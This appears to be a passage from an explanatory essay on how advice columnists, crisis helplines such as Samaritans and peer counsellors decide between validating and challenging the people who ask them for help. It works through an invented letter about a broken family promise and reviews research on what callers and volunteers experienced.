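# When to challenge and when to validate: what advice columnists, helplines and peer counsellors learned, and what AI advisers can take from it

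## Who gives this kind of help, and what it means to challenge someone

People have long taken personal problems to strangers. They write to a newspaper columnist about a marriage, ring a helpline in the middle of the night, or talk to a volunteer whose main qualification is having been through something similar. More recently they have turned to AI chatbots. Whoever replies has to decide how far to go along with what the person says. That person may have the facts wrong, be unfair to somebody who isn't there to object, or be about to do something they will regret. Some helpers think a stranger should say so. Others think a stranger who has heard ten minutes of one side of a story should listen and leave the decision to the person. Columnists, crisis lines and peer counsellors have each worked out rules for this, and the rules conflict.

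### Three kinds of helper

The advice column is by far the oldest form of this help. *The Question Project*, by the historian Mary Beth Norton (2025), traces it to the *Athenian Mercury*, a penny broadsheet that the London bookseller John Dunton started in March 1691 with his two brothers-in-law. Dunton expected coffeehouse questions about scripture, stars and dolphins, but within weeks readers were writing anonymously about courtship and marriage. In one volume from early 1692, nearly a third of the questions were about personal relationships. The answers seldom offered sympathy. In Norton's edition of the letters (2025), a man confesses that he cannot keep away from a woman who he believes is ruining him, and the Athenians tell him to flee her "though it were to the ends of the earth". *Advice Columns as Information Sources* (Aycock, 2020) follows the column into the women's sections of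 twentieth-century newspapers and then online, where Slate has run Dear Prudence since 1998 and separate columns now serve parents, pet owners and office workers. Columnists have rarely had psychological training. Carolyn Hax of *The Washington Post* said her credential was that she "was trained to write". Dear Abby, which Pauline Phillips began in 1956 and her daughter Jeanne took up in 1987, is losing its named author. In July 2026 its distributor, Andrews McMeel Syndication (2026), announced that a team of its own editors would write the column.

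Crisis lines grew partly out of advice columns. When Chad Varah, a Church of England vicar, wrote his first newspaper column, he got 235 letters from troubled readers and thought 14 of the writers were suicidal. The Carlat Report quotes him as saying that this gave him the idea of an emergency number. He took the first call in London on 2 November 1953. According to Samaritans, the charity that grew from his phone line, volunteers at first only sat with people who were waiting to see Varah. Many of those people told the volunteers their troubles and then no longer felt they needed to see him, and in February 1954 he handed the work over to the volunteers. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2018), a guide to setting up a crisis line, lists later lines in Berlin (1956), Los Angeles (1958) and Australia (1963), and estimates that there are more than 1,000 worldwide. The US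 Government Accountability Office counted about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats that went to centres on the national 988 line between July 2022 and September 2025. Many of the people who contact crisis lines are not suicidal. In one American study that the World Health Organization cites, 35.2% of calls came from people in suicidal crisis. Australian callers most often raised family and relationships, which are also the main subject of advice columns.

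Peer counsellors are qualified by shared experience or membership of the same group, not by a clinical licence. The Nightline Association's *Our History* dates Britain's student listening lines to 7 May 1970, when students at the University of Essex, trained by a lecturer and the chaplain, began taking calls. More than thirty Nightlines now take over 30,000 calls a year, and a representative of the Newcastle one described it to Dobson (2025), in *By students for students*, as "just a listening ear". Peer support workers have lived with mental illness or addiction and now support others in the same position, often as employees of a health service. Mutual-help groups have no designated helper. In Alcoholics Anonymous, which began in Ohio in 1935, members speak in turn and help each other stay sober. Some services, including Nightlines, are both peer counselling services and crisis lines. Lifeline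 International's *What Are Crisis Support Services* (2024) describes the "befriending" at the heart of any crisis line as skilful, non-professional support.

### How the setting shapes the reply

A columnist answers one person while thousands of others read the answer, which makes the advice "both private and not", as Aycock puts it. Online, readers also comment, and a columnist at Pajiba calls their comments "the other half" of the advice. This wider audience gives columnists a reason to be blunt that volunteers on the phone lack, since a rebuke may help readers in the same position even if the letter writer ignores it. Crisis line conversations are confidential, though most lines make an exception for emergencies. In a mutual-help group, everyone in the room listens, and most of them have a similar story.

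The columnist usually has to work from a single letter. In her farewell column, *Jeanne Phillips bids adieu as ‘Dear Abby’ goes on*, Jeanne Phillips (2026) answered a woman in Missouri whose brother-in-law, "Hank", kept away from the family except to ask his parents for money. The woman called him manipulative and said none of the family could understand the distance. Phillips replied that manipulating older people into handing over money is elder abuse, and suggested a lawyer. She may have been right, but Hank and his wife presumably have their own account of why they stay away, and a volunteer on the phone could have asked what the family knew of it. The columnist does have more time to answer than a volunteer, who has a few seconds. Dorothy Dix, one of the best-known columnists of the early twentieth century, said she had once rewritten a piece more than fifty times.

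Helpline calls are also short. Good Morning America quoted an average of 14 minutes for 988. Most lines set no time limit, but they treat each call as complete in itself. The World Health Organization says that lines discourage callers from staying in contact with one worker, because the line is always available but that worker may not be. Some callers do reach the same person again, and volunteers interviewed for *Mental wellbeing in crisis line volunteers* recognised the voices of people who rang several times a day. Still, a volunteer who challenges a caller badly will probably not get a second conversation in which to repair the mistake, whereas a peer support worker or fellow group member often will the next week.

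Columnists and volunteers rarely learn what happened to the people they advised. Dear Abby once remarked that few letter writers report back, which prompted one man to write to her thirteen years after she printed his letter, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *He's no longer 'Hurting,' thanks to Abby's advice* (2014). Some columnists check back themselves, as Cary Tennis did in Salon's *Since you asked* (2004). In a column that the Bangor Daily News (2012) carried, Dear Prudence reported on a white husband whom she had scolded for wanting a white egg donor when his wife was Asian. He wrote back that he would keep the wish to himself and would be fine with a biracial child, but would still lean toward a white donor over an Asian one. The scolding had changed what he would say to his wife, but apparently not what he wanted.

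Crisis line volunteers don't get even this much feedback, because callers are anonymous. Willems, Drossaert and colleagues reviewed thirteen studies in *Impact of Crisis Line Volunteering on Mental Wellbeing and the Associated Factors* (2020) and found that not knowing what became of callers can contribute to volunteers' burnout. Other volunteers accept not knowing. In *Connections on the Line* (2025), volunteers on a Hong Kong suicide hotline valued listening partly because they did not have to produce an outcome. Follow-up calls were historically rare, though a Beijing hotline now offers every suicidal caller one after twelve months, and about 80% accept. So both columnists and volunteers formed their convictions about challenging people while knowing very little about the effects of their own replies.

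### Validating a feeling and endorsing an action

The following letter is invented.

> My younger sister Nina dropped out of her nursing course in March. She told me, and made me promise not to tell our parents, who were still paying her rent. In June I told them, because I thought they had a right to know. Nina called me a snake in front of the whole family and hasn't answered a message for three weeks. I was only trying to help. How do I get her to apologise?
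>
> Ruth

Ruth frames her question in a way that already defines the problem and who is at fault. In her framing, Nina's outburst is the problem, Nina's apology is the remedy, and the broken promise is background.

Validation means telling someone that their feelings are understandable. "Three weeks of silence from your sister must hurt" validates Ruth's distress but leaves open whether she should have told her parents. Endorsement means telling someone that their action or plan is right, as in "Your parents were paying the rent, so they had to know, and Nina owes you an apology." A helper can validate Ruth's distress and then tell her that she was wrong to break her promise, or endorse her decision without expressing any sympathy.

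Some real columns contain only one of the two halves. In 1977 Dear Abby told a reader in turmoil over gender identity, "You are not alone. Don't feel guilty." These lines, which the University of Illinois Library's *Asking Abby* reproduces, comfort the reader but recommend no course of action. In her reply to the woman in Missouri, Phillips backed her suspicion of Hank and gave her a next step, but said nothing about the painful years she had described.

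Help-seekers often want both at once, which makes the distinction harder to keep in a live conversation than on paper. A columnist interviewed by Poynter (2021) said some people write in the middle of a terrible choice, wanting permission to continue or to stop, while others, mostly women, ask "Am I crazy?" She says "they never are". That reassures a woman about her own reactions, but if her letter was mainly about somebody else's behaviour, she may well take it as a verdict on him too. With Ruth, a helper could easily slip from "That hurt", which is about her, to "She treated you badly", which is about Nina, whom the helper has never heard from.

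### A scale of challenge

A challenge is any reply in which the helper questions the help-seeker's account, conduct or plan, even slightly. The replies below are ordered by how much of the judging the helper does for Ruth.

1. An open question. "What were you hoping would happen when you told them?" Ruth may notice something in her own answer, or she may not.
2. Raising the absent person's view. "What do you think it was like for Nina when your parents rang her?" The helper has now chosen what Ruth should think about, though not what she should conclude.
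3. Questioning the framing. "You've asked how to get an apology. If she apologised tomorrow and still didn't trust you, would that be enough?"
4. Stating disagreement. "I don't think Nina is the one who should apologise first. She trusted you with something and you passed it on."
5. Telling the person what to do. "Write to her today, say you are sorry you broke your promise, and leave out what she called you."
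6. Intervening without consent, which means sending emergency or protective services although the caller has not agreed. Nothing in Ruth's letter could justify it. Suppose instead that she rings a crisis line, says she intends to end her life tonight and refuses all help, and the volunteer sends an ambulance anyway.

Tone is separate from where a reply falls on the scale. Confrontation is blunt challenge that accuses or pressures the person, and it can happen low on the scale. "What did you expect?" is confrontational even though it has the form of an open question. Confrontation can also come with an instruction, as when the Athenians told a man who hinted at a lady's "private favors" to marry her quickly himself, and insulted them both. Disagreement can be gentle. At the fifth step, an instruction challenges Ruth only if it conflicts with what she meant to do. A helper who drafts her a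 stiff message demanding an apology is both directing her and endorsing her.

The higher steps require the helper to know more. John Paul Brammer, who writes the column "¡Hola Papi!", says in the Columbia Journalism Review that he feels free to tell certain people to go to hell. But he did not answer a letter from a man in Uganda who wanted to approach another man and could have been attacked or killed for it. Brammer was in Brooklyn and could not tell what his advice might lead to.

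Not every helper can use every step, either. A columnist can print an open question but won't hear the answer before the column runs, which tends to push columns up the scale. The sixth step is mainly for crisis lines, but not all of them use it. The World Health Organization notes that some refuse on principle to intervene and that others work where there are no emergency services to send. Nightline volunteers can offer to call an ambulance for a student in immediate danger, according to Britain's National Suicide Prevention Alliance (NSPA), but because this is an offer, the student can refuse.

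### Four positions

Helpers disagree about how far up this scale to go, as much within each setting as between settings. Samaritans and the Nightlines believe the helper should listen without steering, because the decision belongs to the person who has to live with it. Many columnists think someone who asks for an opinion should get an honest one, even if it is that they are in the wrong. Some crisis lines practise collaborative problem-solving, in which helper and caller gather the facts and work out possible steps together. These lines believe the helper should listen until the caller feels understood, and only then raise doubts or press for a plan. Some lines believe that when a life is in immediate danger, the helper should send emergency services whether or not the caller agrees.

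## The case for listening and leaving the decision to the caller

Samaritans tell people who are thinking of ringing that volunteers won't tell them what to do or make decisions for them, but will support the decisions they make. "You are the expert on your own life," Samaritans say, and they add that the volunteer's advice and opinions are not important. The promise of support probably isn't meant as endorsement, though it can sound like it. A volunteer who supports Ruth after she revealed her sister's secret would have given her the same support if she had kept it, so the volunteer is not telling her that she was right to reveal it.

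Befrienders Worldwide's *Guiding policies and practices*, which cover an international network of similar helplines, make self-determination a separate principle. Callers remain responsible for their lives and keep the right to make decisions, including the decision to end their lives, though local law may limit how a centre applies this. Volunteers may not impose their convictions or influence callers on politics, philosophy or religion. Read literally, that rule would still let a volunteer tell Ruth to apologise, so Samaritans are stricter about everyday problems. The network accepts that some of its members are still working towards these practices. Britain's student Nightlines call their service non-directive and non-advisory. A Nightline volunteer will help a student think about whether to leave a course, but won't tell them what to do.

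### Why hold back an opinion?

One reason to leave the decision to the caller is that she knows the people involved better than the volunteer does. Ruth has known her sister Nina all her life, while the volunteer first heard of Nina a few minutes ago. Lucia, whom the Western Mail interviewed about listening, pointed out that people often base advice on what they would do themselves, which may not suit the other person. A volunteer from a family that forgives quickly might tell Ruth to ring Nina tonight, without knowing, as Ruth does, whether Nina would hang up.

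Leaving the decision to the caller can also help her after the call. A caller who has worked out her own plan knows the reasons for it and can change it when something goes wrong, whereas one who was given a plan may have to ring back for the next instruction. For this reason, Befrienders Worldwide wants its centres to review the care they offer, so that callers work towards managing their lives "without dependency or attachment".

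Callers also speak more openly when the listener holds back. In *In their words*, a report on Samaritans' callers in Ireland, Hayes quotes one who sat on the stairs at home and cried while a volunteer listened. Because the volunteer wasn't judging, the caller said, "I got the freedom to talk a lot more clearly". People tidy up their stories for someone who is about to give a verdict. Ruth might admit to a patient listener that she had been angry about the rent for months and that telling her parents felt good. She would be less likely to admit it to someone who had just called her disloyal or taken her side.

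This last argument is the best of them, because it holds even when the helper has excellent judgement. The argument from knowledge is weaker than it looks in a case like Ruth's, because her question is largely about Nina, and being the expert on her own life doesn't make her the expert on Nina's. Callers can also be wrong about facts. Someone who misunderstands what a creditor is allowed to do won't find out by exploring how the debt feels. For this reason, Samaritans offer, where they can, the contact details of an organisation that specialises in the problem.

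### Rogers and befriending

The theory behind non-directive listening comes from psychotherapy. The American psychologist Carl Rogers set it out in *Counseling and Psychotherapy* (1942) as an alternative to the usual practice, in which the counsellor diagnosed the problem and steered the client towards a solution. Rogers thought people could understand their own difficulties and work out what to do about them if the therapist offered the right kind of relationship. In a 1957 paper, he wrote that the therapist had to be genuine, which meant not hiding behind a professional front. The therapist also had to understand the client's experience from the inside and show unconditional positive regard, an acceptance that does not depend on what the client says or has done. The client had to notice at least some of this acceptance and understanding. Rogers claimed that these conditions were sufficient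 for people to change, which would mean that advice is not essential.

Chad Varah arrived at something similar by accident, through the volunteers who sat with his visitors. He called what they did "befriending", to distinguish it from counselling. A befriender kept a person company through a bad time and offered no treatment.

Rogers and Varah both wanted helpers to accept people as they were and let them choose their own direction. It is less clear how much they expected helpers to reveal about themselves. Friends talk about their own lives, and Rogers wanted therapists to be genuine with their clients, but a Samaritans volunteer today is not supposed to disclose personal details or answer direct questions about herself. Rogers also usually had many sessions to earn a client's trust, whereas a volunteer may have only one call.

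### What the volunteer does

Samaritans teach the public a simplified version of the method under the acronym SHUSH: show you care, have patience, use open questions, say it back, have courage. An open question needs more than a yes or no answer. Samaritans' *SHUSH listening tips* suggests "How are you feeling today?", followed by "Tell me more". *How to be a good listener*, from the Irish youth information service spunout, recommends asking "How long has this been going on?" instead of "Has this been going on a long time?", which already contains the listener's guess.

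The University of Cambridge's *Guidelines for listening* (2019) advises against questions beginning with "why", because someone asked why they are depressed may well reply that if they knew, they wouldn't be there. Too many such questions can also feel like an interrogation. If a volunteer asked Ruth why she told her parents, she would probably start defending herself.

The volunteer then says back what she has heard. She may repeat only a word or two, which encourages the caller to go on, or she may summarise the last few minutes. Samaritans want listeners to use this to check that they have understood, without interrupting or offering a solution. Under the Cambridge guidelines, the listener should also give the speaker a chance to correct her. Suppose the volunteer says, "So you're angry with Nina," and Ruth replies, "Not angry. More embarrassed, really." The volunteer got it wrong, but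 Ruth has now mentioned her embarrassment, which wasn't in her letter.

Volunteers also learn not to fill silences. Darran, who explained the method for the BBC's *How to talk like a Samaritan*, said that a silence can be as informative as talk and gives the caller room to speak. He warned against saying "I know how you feel" or "that must be terrible!", since the listener can't know how the caller feels and shouldn't impose an emotional response. According to CIRAS's *Small talk saves lives*, railway staff hear the same warning in training based on the Samaritans model, along with advice to be honest about not having solutions.

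This makes the method stricter than ordinary validation. A volunteer who says "Three weeks of silence from your sister must hurt" is being kind, but is also telling Ruth what she feels. A volunteer who follows Darran's advice would ask what the three weeks have been like, then use whatever word Ruth chose.

Ruth may eventually ask, "So what should I do?" The volunteer gives the question back to her. Lucia suggests asking "What do you want to do?" and "How are you feeling about it?" If Ruth says she would like to write to Nina but is afraid to, the volunteer can ask what she would want the letter to say, what she is afraid of, and what else she has considered. If Ruth asks again, the volunteer doesn't treat the question as improper. She can say that she doesn't know what would be right for the two sisters, and perhaps mention a family mediation service.

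Samaritans answer emails as well as calls, and aim to do so within 24 hours. A volunteer might reply to Ruth's letter like this.

> Dear Ruth,
>
> Thank you for writing to us. You told your parents about Nina's course because you thought they had a right to know, and you were trying to help. Since then she has called you a snake in front of your family, and you haven't heard from her for three weeks.
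>
> What have those three weeks been like for you?
>
> You mention that Nina made you promise not to tell. How do you feel about that now? And you ask how to get her to apologise. If she did, what would you hope to happen next?
>
> We can't tell you what to do about Nina, but if it would help to write more about any of this, we'd like to hear from you.

The reply attributes Ruth's reasons to her without agreeing or disagreeing with them. On the scale of challenge in the previous section, it goes no higher than a mild question about her framing. But it emphasizes the broken promise, which Ruth had mentioned only in passing. A volunteer with different sympathies might have asked about the rent instead.

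### What callers valued and what frustrated them

Samaritans paid for a two-year independent evaluation of their telephone and email service by Kristian Pollock and colleagues, then mostly at the University of Nottingham. The team spent more than 200 hours observing in branches, interviewed 66 volunteers as well as callers, and ran an online survey between May 2008 and May 2009. Because callers are anonymous, the researchers couldn't approach them directly, so they advertised the survey and waited for people to come forward. *Callers’ Experiences of Contacting a National Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Coveney, Pollock and colleagues, 2012) analysed 1,309 responses. The respondents do not represent everyone who rings, since 78% were women and many preferred to make contact by email.

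The respondents rated their last contact on scales from 1 to 10. Feeling listened to had the highest median of any item, at 9. The medians were 7 for feeling understood, 6 for feeling supported and 5 for feeling cared for. Asked whether they felt worse or better overall than before the contact, respondents gave a median of 7. A typical respondent therefore felt that the volunteer had listened very well, but did not feel especially cared for. The respondents were often in serious distress, and one contact can't do everything, but a befriending service would presumably hope for more than a 5 on feeling cared for.

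The complaints suggest one reason. Some callers described volunteers as impersonal, scripted or "robotic". They wanted to know who they were about to confide in, and felt rebuffed when the volunteer would reveal nothing. Willems and colleagues, in their review of volunteers' wellbeing, also read the Nottingham research as showing that the ban on self-disclosure gets in the way of trust. The ban keeps the conversation on the caller and protects volunteers from the sexual and abusive calls they regularly get. But it's hard to see how a volunteer who deflects every personal question can show the genuineness that Rogers thought essential.

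About 40% of the respondents suggested improvements. Most often these were practical, such as cost and webchat, but 192 responses concerned how volunteers conducted the conversation, including their use of silence. When a volunteer pauses to give callers room to speak, some can evidently feel that nobody is there. Users of Shout, a British text line, have made a similar complaint. Mental Health Innovations' *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* reports that 84% of those who left feedback found their conversation helpful, while dissatisfied texters often mentioned abrupt endings and conversations that felt robotic. Satisfied texters praised useful advice as well as volunteers' empathy.

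The Irish research that Hayes describes shows more directly which callers like the method. Between July and September 2024, a team at University College Cork surveyed 395 people who had used Samaritans, along with people who had referred or known callers. Of the callers, 79% felt that the volunteer listened to them and 84% had found a safe space to speak freely. Their main reason for preferring Samaritans was that volunteers really listen and do not send callers elsewhere, offer instant solutions or tell them what to do. Callers who had rung about an emotional or mental health crisis were the most satisfied, while those who wanted advice on a specific problem, such as money or bullying, were less satisfied.

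That pattern fits the method well. Someone in despair may already have had plenty of advice but nobody to hear them out, while someone whose landlord has just changed the locks needs to know the law. Hayes recommends telling people before they ring that they will get emotional support rather than direct advice, which should spare some of them a wasted call. One volunteer described callers' "hope and an expectation that we can fix it", and said volunteers were not really there to do that.

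About two-thirds of people who had rung once felt that the volunteer listened to them, compared with 89% of those who had rung ten times or more and all of those who rang daily, weekly or fortnightly. Hayes takes the difference as a sign that familiarity improves the experience. That may be part of it, but people who disliked their first call had little reason to ring again. The sample also underrepresents men, who made up 17.5% of respondents but about half of actual callers, and more than a third of respondents had last made contact over five years earlier.

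Callers seem to believe that the decision stays with them. *Trust and Empathy Online*, Samaritans' report on its email service, found that only 2–3% of users appeared actively to distrust the organisation over confidentiality, anonymity and self-determination. In a separate study of the telephone helpline, commissioned by Samaritans, most callers said the call had helped them see that they had options and feel more able to make choices, which is what non-directive listening is supposed to achieve. But these are callers' own impressions, and only studies comparing outcomes can show whether satisfied callers would have done as well or better with a different sort of helper.

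### The strain on volunteers

Listening without intervening is harder on volunteers than it sounds. They usually want to help, and then learn in training that they must not do most of what they would do for a friend. The main evidence on this in the review by Willems and colleagues is Yanay and Yanay's *The decline of motivation?* (2008), which is based on interviews with twenty new volunteers. The rule against intervening left volunteers confused and vulnerable, and some thought of giving up. Half of the twenty dropped out immediately after training.

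The rule probably doesn't explain all of those departures. Yanay and Yanay also found that the training could be so emotionally rewarding that some people had got what they came for before they took a call. Twenty interviews can't separate the two explanations, but they make it plausible that the method requires people to do something unnatural, particularly at the start.

Experienced volunteers don't seem to lose the wish to make a difference. Gilat and Rosenau (2011), in *Volunteers' perspective of effective interactions with helpline callers*, analysed twelve accounts of the most helpful calls volunteers remembered. Nearly all were about a crisis, not continuing emotional support. In the typical account, the volunteer built an equal relationship with the caller, narrowed the conversation to a single problem, managed its pace, and tried to change how the caller felt, thought or behaved.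 Samaritans volunteers in the Nottingham evaluation similarly thought a good call was one in which the caller gained some insight and "moved on". They also admitted to judging callers. Some said they kept an open mind on the phone and voiced their opinions to colleagues afterwards.

This doesn't make the volunteers hypocrites, because the rule governs what they do with an opinion, and nobody could follow a rule against having one. But a volunteer who has an opinion and hopes for a particular change will find it hard to keep them out of her questions.

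### Do listeners steer anyway?

Awkwardly for this case, many respondents to the Nottingham survey said they had been given advice. On a scale from 1 for none to 10, the median rating for being given advice was 8, and at least a quarter of those who answered gave a 10. The median for having found a solution was 7. Coveney and colleagues call the extent of the advice notable, given that Samaritans are committed to not giving any.

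Callers may have reported getting advice for several reasons. Volunteers may break the rule against giving it when a distressed person begs them for an answer. Satisfied callers may have given high marks to everything that sounded good, including advice, although the low score for feeling cared for counts against this. Or volunteers may have asked questions, as they had been trained to, and callers took the questions as advice. The researchers used a questionnaire and did not listen to calls, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

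Recordings from other helplines support the third reading. Butler, Potter, Danby and colleagues (2010), in *Advice-implicative interrogatives*, studied calls to Kids Helpline, an Australian service for children and young people whose counsellors try to let the young person lead. They used conversation analysis, which examines recordings turn by turn to see what each remark does and how the other person takes it. The counsellors often asked whether some course of action might be possible or relevant. A counsellor might ask Ruth, for example, "Is writing to Nina something you could do?" This asks for information, but it also suggests that writing to Nina is worth considering, because the counsellor has picked that action out of many. Butler and colleagues therefore treat these questions as a way of advising. They distinguish them from plain advice because, by asking, the counsellor concedes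 that the caller knows better whether the idea would work in her life.

Hepburn and Potter's *Designing the recipient* (2011) examines how callers' resistance to advice was handled on a British child protection helpline, where the callers were typically adults worried about a child. When a caller kept resisting, the call-taker would often restate the advice as something close to a commonplace, which is hard to dispute, and add a tag such as "isn't it?" The call-taker then carried on talking, so the caller never had a proper opening to disagree. If a call-taker said to Ruth, "Well, somebody has to make the first move, don't they, and it's often the older one who...", she would have to interrupt to answer the question.

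A child protection line has duties that a listening service doesn't, and its staff are expected to advise, so the recordings are poor evidence of how often Samaritans or Nightline volunteers pressure callers. They do show that phrasing something as a question doesn't guarantee that the caller is free to answer as they choose.

Listeners reply that the freedom to refuse matters more than perfect neutrality. A volunteer has to ask about something, and her choice will direct the caller's attention, but she can leave the conclusion open. If she asks Ruth whether she could write to her sister, Ruth can answer that Nina would tear the letter up, and the conversation continues with a useful new fact. If the volunteer had told Ruth to write, the same answer would have meant rejecting her advice, and Ruth might have found it easier to say "yes, I'll do that" and hang up.

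This reply is good as far as it goes, and it suggests a fair test of whether a volunteer is listening or steering. A volunteer who is leaving the decision to the caller will drop an idea once the caller says no, rather than raise it again in new wording. The test is less reassuring for callers who find it hard to say no to anyone in authority, such as a child talking to an adult, or a frightened person who assumes the volunteer must know best. They may take a hint as an instruction without either person saying so.

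The freedom to refuse also has a drawback. The volunteer who wrote to Ruth asked how Ruth felt about the promise, possibly because she thought Ruth had treated Nina badly. If Ruth replies that the promise doesn't bother her and she still wants an apology, a volunteer who keeps to the method can't press her further.

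## The case for telling people plainly what the helper thinks

A columnist who thought Ruth had treated Nina badly would tell her so. Daniel Lavery, who answered about forty questions a week as Slate's Dear Prudence between 2015 and 2021, explains why in *Daniel M. Lavery on the Reckless Optimism of Advice Columnists*. A column is public, but the letter writer is anonymous and will probably never deal with the columnist again. Neither has to save face or keep a relationship going, so the columnist can say what he thinks. The letter writer can ignore him, do the opposite or write to someone else. Lavery had no way to monitor what his letter writers did.

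Samaritans and Lavery agree that the decision belongs to the person seeking help. Unlike Samaritans, Lavery trusts that person to treat a stranger's opinion as only a suggestion.

Letter writers have also asked for an opinion, usually from someone whose opinions they know. Dan Savage, who has written the sex-advice column Savage Love for more than thirty years, says in NPR's *Dan Savage Looks At What Has Changed* that being asked is the only qualification anyone needs for giving advice. Most people who write to him have read him for years. Emily Yoffe, Lavery's predecessor as Dear Prudence, told Harvey (2012) in *My Boss Has Body Odour and I Have Sex with My Twin*, a discussion among four columnists, that her correspondents know she might not take their side. A columnist therefore has better grounds for being frank than a helpline volunteer, whose callers can't choose who answers and haven't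 agreed to hear a frank opinion.

Friends know more than columnists but risk more by speaking up. In The Glasgow Guardian's *Horizontal advice with Cheryl Strayed* (2023), Strayed, who wrote the column Dear Sugar, says she might tell a letter writer to leave a partner but would seldom say so outright to a friend, who could go home and repeat it to her husband. James McConnachie answers letters about sex and relationships for the London newspaper Metro with a clinical psychologist, Angharad Rudkin. In McConnachie's *Adventures of an agony uncle*, Rudkin suggests that a woman's friends may have said only that they weren't sure about the way her partner treats her. The columnists may be the first to tell her that his behaviour is abusive and won't change. A woman in that position might take a listener's open question as a sign that the listener isn't sure either.

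McConnachie thinks most of these women already know the answer and want permission to act on it. He tells them plainly what he thinks, but he isn't challenging them much, because he is endorsing a plan they have half made. Ruth would find plain speaking harder to take, since she wants an apology and the columnist may think she owes one.

### When columnists are blunt

Few columnists are blunt with everyone. In The Harvard Crimson's *Ask Her About It* (2001), Carolyn Hax said she enjoyed it when someone who was obviously acting selfishly asked for backup "and then I get to say, 'well, no.'" She tried to be compassionate with people in obvious pain. This rule is easy to follow when a letter writer is plainly selfish or plainly in pain, but it is harder to apply to Ruth, who is in pain and also wants backup.

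Hax later thought she had been too harsh. She told Tornoe in *A Q&A with The Washington Post advice columnist Carolyn Hax* that when she reread her early work after 25 years, she found much of it hard to read because it was so aggressive. By then she had been hurt more herself and had known many people in pain, and public argument had become so mean that combative advice was no longer fun. She would still tell people plainly whose decision something was, but she had seen too many unlikely relationships succeed to trust her old ideas about how couples should live.

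Alison Green, who writes the workplace column Ask a Manager, has become similarly cautious. In The Billfold's *An Advice Columnist Roundtable Featuring "Ask A Manager" and Businesslady, Continued!* (2016), she says she used to be much quicker to tell people to leave a bad job. Now she is more likely to add that it depends on their options, or to say that they can stay but should be realistic about what staying will be like. That last answer is still plain, and she can give it without knowing how much money the person has saved.

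Lavery was usually milder than his case for frankness might suggest. He told Culver (2024), in *Ask me anything*, that he took letter writers at their word unless something in the letter showed that they had missed the point. In a handful of cases he told them the problem was theirs and they needed to reassess the whole situation. At other times he said that everything might have happened as they described, but they had passed up several chances to talk to the other person before it blew up. He could have said that to Ruth, who had from March to June to tell Nina that she couldn't keep the secret any longer.

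Some columnists avoid verdicts almost entirely. Philippa Perry, a psychotherapist who began as a Samaritans volunteer, says in Welldoing's *Q+A with Philippa Perry* (2017) that she rarely tells people what to do and isn't interested in blaming them. But she does steer them. When a reader complains about a mother-in-law, Perry asks her to try to see the mother-in-law's point of view, and other readers ask in the comments why she should. Perry answers, in Saga's *Philippa Perry*, that the letter writer is the one who wants something to change. This lets Perry ask the letter writer to move first without deciding who was in the wrong.

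Jennifer Peepas, who started the online column Captain Awkward in 2011, had a different complaint about plain advice. Columnists kept telling people to have an honest conversation with whoever was upsetting them, but Peepas thought that many of these people "would rather chew their own leg off". She had felt the same way until she learned, as an adult, how to have such conversations, so she built her column around what to say. If she is right, a columnist's advice to Ruth to apologise is incomplete unless he also helps her with the first line.

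### Who the letter writer blames

Ruth asked how to get Nina to apologise. Columnists should expect such questions, judging by *Newspaper advice columns as a mental health resource* (Dibner, 1974), which found that letter writers blamed other people for their problems and did not see themselves as needing to change. The study started from the idea that people choose where to go for help according to what they think the problem is. A man who thinks his wife is the problem, for example, has less reason to look for a therapist than one who blames himself.

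A columnist should therefore question the framing first, because any direct answer accepts it. Suppose he tells Ruth to wait a month, take Nina to lunch and explain how hurt she was. The advice is mild and sensible, but it assumes that Nina owes the apology and leaves Ruth depending on something she can't control. Hax told The Harvard Crimson that she could offer only a view from a distance and a suggestion of what the person could actually do.

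Dibner thought columns might appeal to people who would not go for help anywhere else, and to some who were on their way to a professional. Jeanne Phillips, the second Dear Abby, says in Psychiatric News' *'Dear Abby' Gets Earful From People With Schizophrenia* that people tell her things they wouldn't tell their doctor. If the columnist answers their question without challenging it, perhaps nobody else will ever challenge it.

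But a person who blames someone else can be right. Dibner's letter writers also wrote more than fifty years ago, and not all columnists describe theirs the same way. Robin Abrahams answered etiquette questions for The Boston Globe for twenty years, and Harvard Gazette's *From sending thank-you notes to social faux pas, she's ruled on it all* (2025) reports that she got few letters from people clearly wrong but convinced they were right. Lavery also found such letters rare. Many of McConnachie's correspondents make the opposite mistake, asking whether a partner's behaviour is acceptable when it plainly isn't.

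A columnist who expects every letter writer to be making excuses can seriously harm someone who already blames herself. Review of Journalism's *Old Questions, New World* describes a letter to Ellie Tesher of the Toronto Star from a woman whose boyfriend had repeatedly threatened to kill her and had pointed a gun at her head. She had been unfaithful, and she asked whether that justified his anger. Tesher replied that the woman's "careless cheating" was deplorable and had led to the situation. The woman already half believed that the threats were her fault, and Tesher's reply, though blunt, did not challenge that belief. Challenging it would have meant telling her that nothing she had done justified the threats.

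### Working from a single letter

Columnists have developed ways to deal with what letter writers leave out. Lynn Coady, a novelist who wrote an advice column for The Globe and Mail, told Harvey that a columnist has to see a situation from every side, as a novelist does, and work out how the apparent villain would justify his behaviour. Strayed said in the same discussion that people don't always tell the whole story, "so we have to imagine". The workplace columnist who writes as Businesslady asks how far each letter writer is spinning events in her own favour, and whether the letter writer might herself be the office slacker.

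Asking people for missing details is safer than imagining them. Savage said email let him write back and forth with people to get more information, which was hard when letters came by post. Columnists who don't do this can at least say what their advice depends on. Green told Review of Journalism that she adds a lot of caveats, for instance that her answer won't work with a certain kind of boss and that the writer should then try something else.

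Columnists can ask an expert about facts of medicine or law, but nobody can look up whether Nina felt betrayed. Ann Landers pioneered the use of experts in her column, according to Castro in *Advice for the Lonely Hearts*. More recently, Information Today reports, the sex-advice columnist Rich Juzwiak quoted two professors and linked to three studies to answer a question about how easily an infection passes between partners.

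The columnist may also decide that someone else should help. Dear Abby investigated every service before sending readers to it, and Castro describes her visiting a Gamblers Anonymous meeting disguised in a blond wig. Perry often recommends therapy but always says why, because she doesn't want to send people a standard reply. Explaining the recommendation matters more in a column than on a helpline, since someone who has just read that she is in the wrong could easily take "see a therapist" as a second insult.

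### A columnist's reply to Ruth

A columnist who followed these habits might answer Ruth like this.

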